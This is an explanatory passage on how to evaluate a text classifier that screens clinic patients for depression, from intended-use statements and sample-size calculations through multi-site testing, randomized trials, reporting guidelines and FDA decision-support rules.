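Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when staff act on a text classifier's flags. Before a trial to test this is worth running, developers have to answer several questions that are cheaper to study, and a bad answer to any of them can end the project. The table gives a reasonable order for answering them for a depression classifier in a clinic where 5% of patients have depression. No law prescribes this exact order, and the sizes are rough.

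| Stage | Question | Design | Rough size | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Who will do what with a flag? | A written statement, agreed with clinicians and patients | One page | The clinic can't assess the people it would flag |
| 2. Fixed model | What exactly is under test? | Freeze the model, software and threshold | 1,000 patients to set the threshold | No threshold does more good than harm |
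| 3. Accuracy | How many cases does it find? | Structured interviews with consecutive patients | 3,900 patients, 196 of them with depression | A questionnaire works better |
| 4. Other sites | Do the error rates hold elsewhere? | The same test at three different clinics | 1,000 patients per clinic | Sensitivity drops sharply at one of them |
| 5. Silent running | Does it work in the daily routine? | Score real accounts but hide the results from staff | 2,000 patients | Far more flags than expected |
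| 6. Randomized trial | Do patients get better? | Show staff a random half of the flags | 8,900 patients, 1,650 of them flagged | No benefit, or harm |
| 7. Monitoring | Does it still work? | Interview random samples of patients | 800 unflagged patients a year | Missed cases exceed an agreed limit |

The preregistered PTSD models have completed stage 2 and been tested once on new people. PREVIA's developers compared it with clinicians' interviews, as stage 3 requires, but only 43 of their patients developed PTSD. Neither study tested whether patients benefited.

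### Intended use and a fixed model

An intended-use statement names the patients, the condition, the people who see the result and what they do next. For example, adults type an account of their problems before a first appointment, a nurse sees a flag for possible major depression, and the clinic offers every flagged patient an interview within two weeks. The statement should also list exclusions, such as emergencies, patients under 18 and text written for another purpose.

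Writing this down takes almost no effort and can show that a plan is unworkable. Among 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have the condition, a classifier with 85% sensitivity and specificity would flag 1,850. A clinic that can interview only 500 of them needs a different threshold or more staff, and should know this before anyone collects data.

A new use also needs new evidence. Ji and colleagues released MentalBERT for "the automatic detection of mental disorders in online social content for non-clinical use". Screening patients from intake forms would change both the type of text and the purpose. They add that future research must examine possible problems with bias, fairness and uncertainty. A company that wants to build a clinical product on MentalBERT should ask them for permission and would have to collect the clinical evidence itself.

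Developers then freeze everything that affects a score, including the model's weights, the software version, the input length, any prompt and the threshold. They need a separate group of patients to set the threshold, and a small group is not enough, as the experiment with PHQ-9 cutoffs showed. Hosted commercial models are difficult to freeze.

### Accuracy in consecutive patients

In a consecutive sample, researchers invite every eligible patient who arrives during the study, including the unclear cases that a hand-picked sample would leave out. A clinician interviews each patient without seeing the classifier's score or the written account.

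The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on how many of these patients have depression. If the expected sensitivity is $p$ and the researchers want a 95% margin of error of $d$, they need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

people with depression to estimate a sensitivity of 85% within five points. At 5% prevalence, that means screening 196 / 0.05, or about 3,900 patients. In a group like PREVIA's, where 30% developed the condition, about 650 patients would be enough.

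If each interview takes an hour, 3,900 of them would keep one clinician busy full-time for more than two years. Interviewing only the flagged patients would take much less time, but nobody would find the missed cases, and sensitivity would appear to be 100%. It would be better for researchers to interview every flagged patient and a random fifth of the others, then count each missed case they find five times. If specificity is also 85%, this takes about 1,370 interviews, but they would find only about six missed cases, and the margin of error for sensitivity would grow from five points to about ten.

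The same patients should also fill in the PHQ-9, so that the researchers can compare both the classifier and the questionnaire with the interview. If the questionnaire works better, the developers should stop, or limit the intended use to patients who don't complete questionnaires.

### Other clinics and silent running

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A good result describes a model's accuracy in one group at one time, so the developers have to test the unchanged classifier in other clinics, preferably ones with different patients and intake questions. At 5% prevalence, 1,000 patients per clinic would include about 50 with depression. The margin of error for sensitivity would then be about ten percentage points, which is wide but still narrow enough to detect a fall from 85% to 65%.

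During silent running, the software scores accounts as patients submit them, but staff don't see the results. This can expose practical faults that don't appear in a research dataset, such as accounts in another language, empty forms or a missing attention mask. Among 2,000 patients, the example classifier should flag about 370, give or take 34. If it flags 600, either the patients or the software must differ from those in the earlier tests. Staff should keep reading the accounts as usual during this stage, because a patient may write about suicide and nobody will be checking the scores.

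A small live pilot can follow, in which a few clinicians see the flags and researchers observe how they use them.

### A randomized trial

The most direct trial design is to score every patient with the classifier, then show staff the flags for a random half of the flagged patients. All patients otherwise get their usual care.

The trial has to be large because most flags are false. Suppose that acting on a flag lowers the PHQ-9 score of a person with depression by three points on average and does nothing for anyone else. Only 23% of the flagged patients have depression, so the average benefit among all flagged patients is 0.69 points. If scores have a standard deviation of five points, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting this benefit needs

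$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times 5^2}{0.69^2} \approx 823$$

flagged patients in each half. That makes about 1,650 in total, from about 8,900 screened. These numbers assume that nobody drops out, and three points may well be too optimistic. If the benefit is half as large, the trial has to be four times the size.

This design leaves out everyone the classifier doesn't flag, so it can't detect harm to people like Chloe, the missed patient whose low score may reassure staff. To include them, researchers could randomly assign whole clinics to use the classifier or not, then follow up a sample of all patients.

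### Monitoring after release

Even a frozen model can become less accurate as patients, intake questions or everyday language change. The number of flags is easy to track, but it doesn't reveal missed cases. If the error rates stay the same, a clinic that interviews 800 randomly chosen unflagged patients over a year should find about seven with depression. Finding 15 would be unlikely to happen by chance, and the clinic should then suspend the classifier until the developers find the cause.

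### Guidelines for reporting and judging the studies

Several guidelines cover parts of this sequence. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out what researchers should report when they measure the accuracy of an AI-based diagnostic test.

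DECIDE-AI is for early studies in live care, such as the small pilot. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Under its checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers describe the intended patients and users, current practice and the system's planned place in care. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI applies to the trial protocol and CONSORT-AI to the final trial report, including an analysis of the system's errors.

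A study can follow every reporting rule and still be badly designed. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the design, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions cover the participants, the predictors (here the text), the outcome (here the label) and the analysis.

| Guideline | What it is for | Stages in the sequence above |
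|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting the development or testing of a prediction model | 2 to 4 |
| STARD-AI | Reporting the accuracy of an AI-based diagnostic test | 3 and 4 |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting early use in live care | The pilot after stage 5 |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Writing trial protocols and reports | 6 |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging bias and relevance | 2 to 4 |

#### PROBAST+AI and a forum study

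Suppose a team trains BERT to separate posts in r/depression from posts in other forums, tests it on equal numbers of each, and proposes it for screening in clinics. The next table applies the main PROBAST+AI questions, slightly reworded, to this proposal.

| Question | Answer for this study |
|---|---|
| Are the participants representative? | No. They are people who post in certain forums, not a clinic's patients. |
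| Did the team define and assess the outcome appropriately? | No. The label records a forum, and nobody assessed the writers. |
| Did the team assess the outcome without using the predictors? | Doubtful. A post's topic affects both its words and where it appears. If the label came from a stated diagnosis, the answer would be no. |
| Was the time between text and outcome appropriate? | Unknown. Nobody knows whether or when the writers were ill. |
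| Was the sample large enough? | Unclear if the team counted posts and not people. |
| If the team balanced the categories, did it test on unbalanced data? | No. Half of the test posts are positive. |
| Did the team avoid data leakage? | Unclear unless it kept each author's posts together. |
| Did it measure calibration, discrimination and net benefit? | Usually not. Most teams report accuracy and F1. |

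As evidence about screening patients for depression, this study has a high risk of bias.

Arias de la Torre and colleagues used PROBAST+AI to assess ten studies of depression screening. They rated most of them at low risk of bias for predictors because the researchers had described the model's architecture and features in detail. This is a weak reason, because the predictor questions are about whether researchers collected and processed the input in the same way for everyone, which a detailed description of a neural network doesn't show. Only one of the ten studies compared results for men and women, with nearly equal AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86.

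### What counts as a medical device in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets and intends to apply that law. The agency issued it on January 6, reissued it with a small correction on January 29, and still listed it as final in September 2026.

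Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. The second column of the table is an interpretation, because the FDA gives no example of a classifier that screens narratives.

| FDA's criterion | A classifier that flags possible depression for a nurse |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | Probably met for typed text. Software that analyzes the sound of a voice would fail. |
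| It uses medical information about the patient | Probably met for symptoms a patient describes to the clinic, but doubtful for private messages. |
| It gives a health professional recommendations, not a specific diagnosis or directive | Doubtful, because a flag for one condition resembles a diagnosis. |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Usually not met, because a BERT score comes without reasons. |

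FDA has relaxed the third criterion. It does not intend to enforce device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist, with a clinician reviewing the result. Software that recommends a mental-health assessment seems similar to this example.

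The fourth criterion is harder for a language model to meet. FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used and what is known about the individual patient. In one of its examples, developers trained a program on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program still counts as a device, partly because clinicians can't see which variables influenced a recommendation. In another example, a program that ranks treatments for depression counts as a device because clinicians get neither the full reports of the underlying studies nor an indication of which studies best match the patient.

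A fine-tuned BERT model has the same problem as the mammogram program, and the explanations a large language model writes for its outputs do not reliably solve it. Most classifiers that flag a condition from a narrative would therefore probably count as medical devices.

Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians have no time to check its reasoning. For example, FDA would regulate software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. It would presumably also regulate software that warns that a patient may attempt suicide tonight. It is less clear whether a tool like PREVIA, which predicts PTSD a month ahead, counts as urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical".

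#### Apps for the public

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that makes such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, though the agency doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

A diary app might instead qualify as a wellness product under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). The app could offer to help users manage stress. It could also suggest that seeing a professional may help, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the result abnormal. An app that tells users their entries show signs of depression, or that advertises screening for depression, would not qualify. FDA does not check whether wellness products work. The guidance also does not specifically address products that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

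#### What FDA's advisers wanted to see

On November 6, 2025, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health. Its main example was a prescription chatbot that treats depression, but members also considered a version that diagnoses depression without a clinician. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records their view that current AI systems can't reliably rule out other conditions, judge severity and detect suicidality. For autonomous diagnosis, they wanted close agreement with clinicians, extensive randomized trials and a way for the system to stop or get help when it is uncertain. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that studies should analyze false negatives and recruit participants who resemble real patients.

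A classifier that only prompts an interview is less risky than one that diagnoses on its own, because the clinician can rule out other conditions. But the interview protects only the patients the classifier flags, so the advice about false negatives matters as much for screening as for diagnosis.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Grace Chang, who runs Kintsugi, which screens for depression and anxiety from the sound of people's voices, complained of long regulatory cycles and asked for faster decisions. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted developers to analyze performance drift before authorization. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research organization NCHR, doubted that anyone could properly evaluate systems that change constantly. Another reason to freeze the classifier early is that it avoids part of this problem.

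#### Authorized products

By the time of the meeting, FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The authorized diagnostic aids named in the minutes are for ADHD and autism, and none detects depression or PTSD from written accounts. Kintsugi was preparing an application through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device, but its product analyzes voices rather than text. The minutes are now a year old, so a clinic that is offered a text-based product should check FDA's public device databases for it.

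Developers also have less FDA guidance on clinical testing than they used to. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on January 7, 2026. The decision-support guidance that FDA reissued later that month still refers developers to a document with the same name as the withdrawn guidance, from an international forum of regulators.

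The FDA's decisions apply only in the United States. The European Union and the United Kingdom have their own laws on medical devices and health data, so a clinic there can't treat a US authorization or exemption as permission.

### Does ordering a waiting list need the full sequence?

Some clinics may want to use a classifier only to decide whose narrative a clinician reviews first. The argument for lighter requirements is that everyone still gets a human assessment, and the usual alternative, reviewing narratives by date of arrival, is not based on need.

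Suppose a clinic sees ten patients a week and has 100 waiting, 20 of them severely ill. If it sees them in order of arrival, the average wait is about five weeks, whether or not they are severely ill. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity would move 16 severely ill patients and 16 others to the front. The average wait for severely ill patients would fall to 2.7 weeks, so even a mediocre classifier could help them as a group. Requiring a trial with thousands of patients would delay that benefit, and small companies might not be able to pay for it.

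The argument against using a classifier to order a waiting list is that it only moves delays from one person to another. The classifier in this example misses four severely ill patients, and their average wait grows from 5 weeks to 6.7 weeks. The Kingston software missed a much larger share of its severely ill patients. Human review offers little protection if it comes at the end of the wait. Staff may also trust the order too much, and the FDA warns that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions.

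The advisory committee favored stricter rules for riskier uses, and it's reasonable to ask less of a waiting-list tool than of one that decides who gets an assessment. But the first five stages are still necessary, because they would reveal a sensitivity as low as Kingston's. The large trial of symptoms is easier to omit, provided a clinician reads every account within a few days and can change the order. Instead, a clinic could get an answer within months from a much smaller trial that uses the classifier for patients who join the list in randomly chosen weeks and compares how long severely ill patients wait with and without it.
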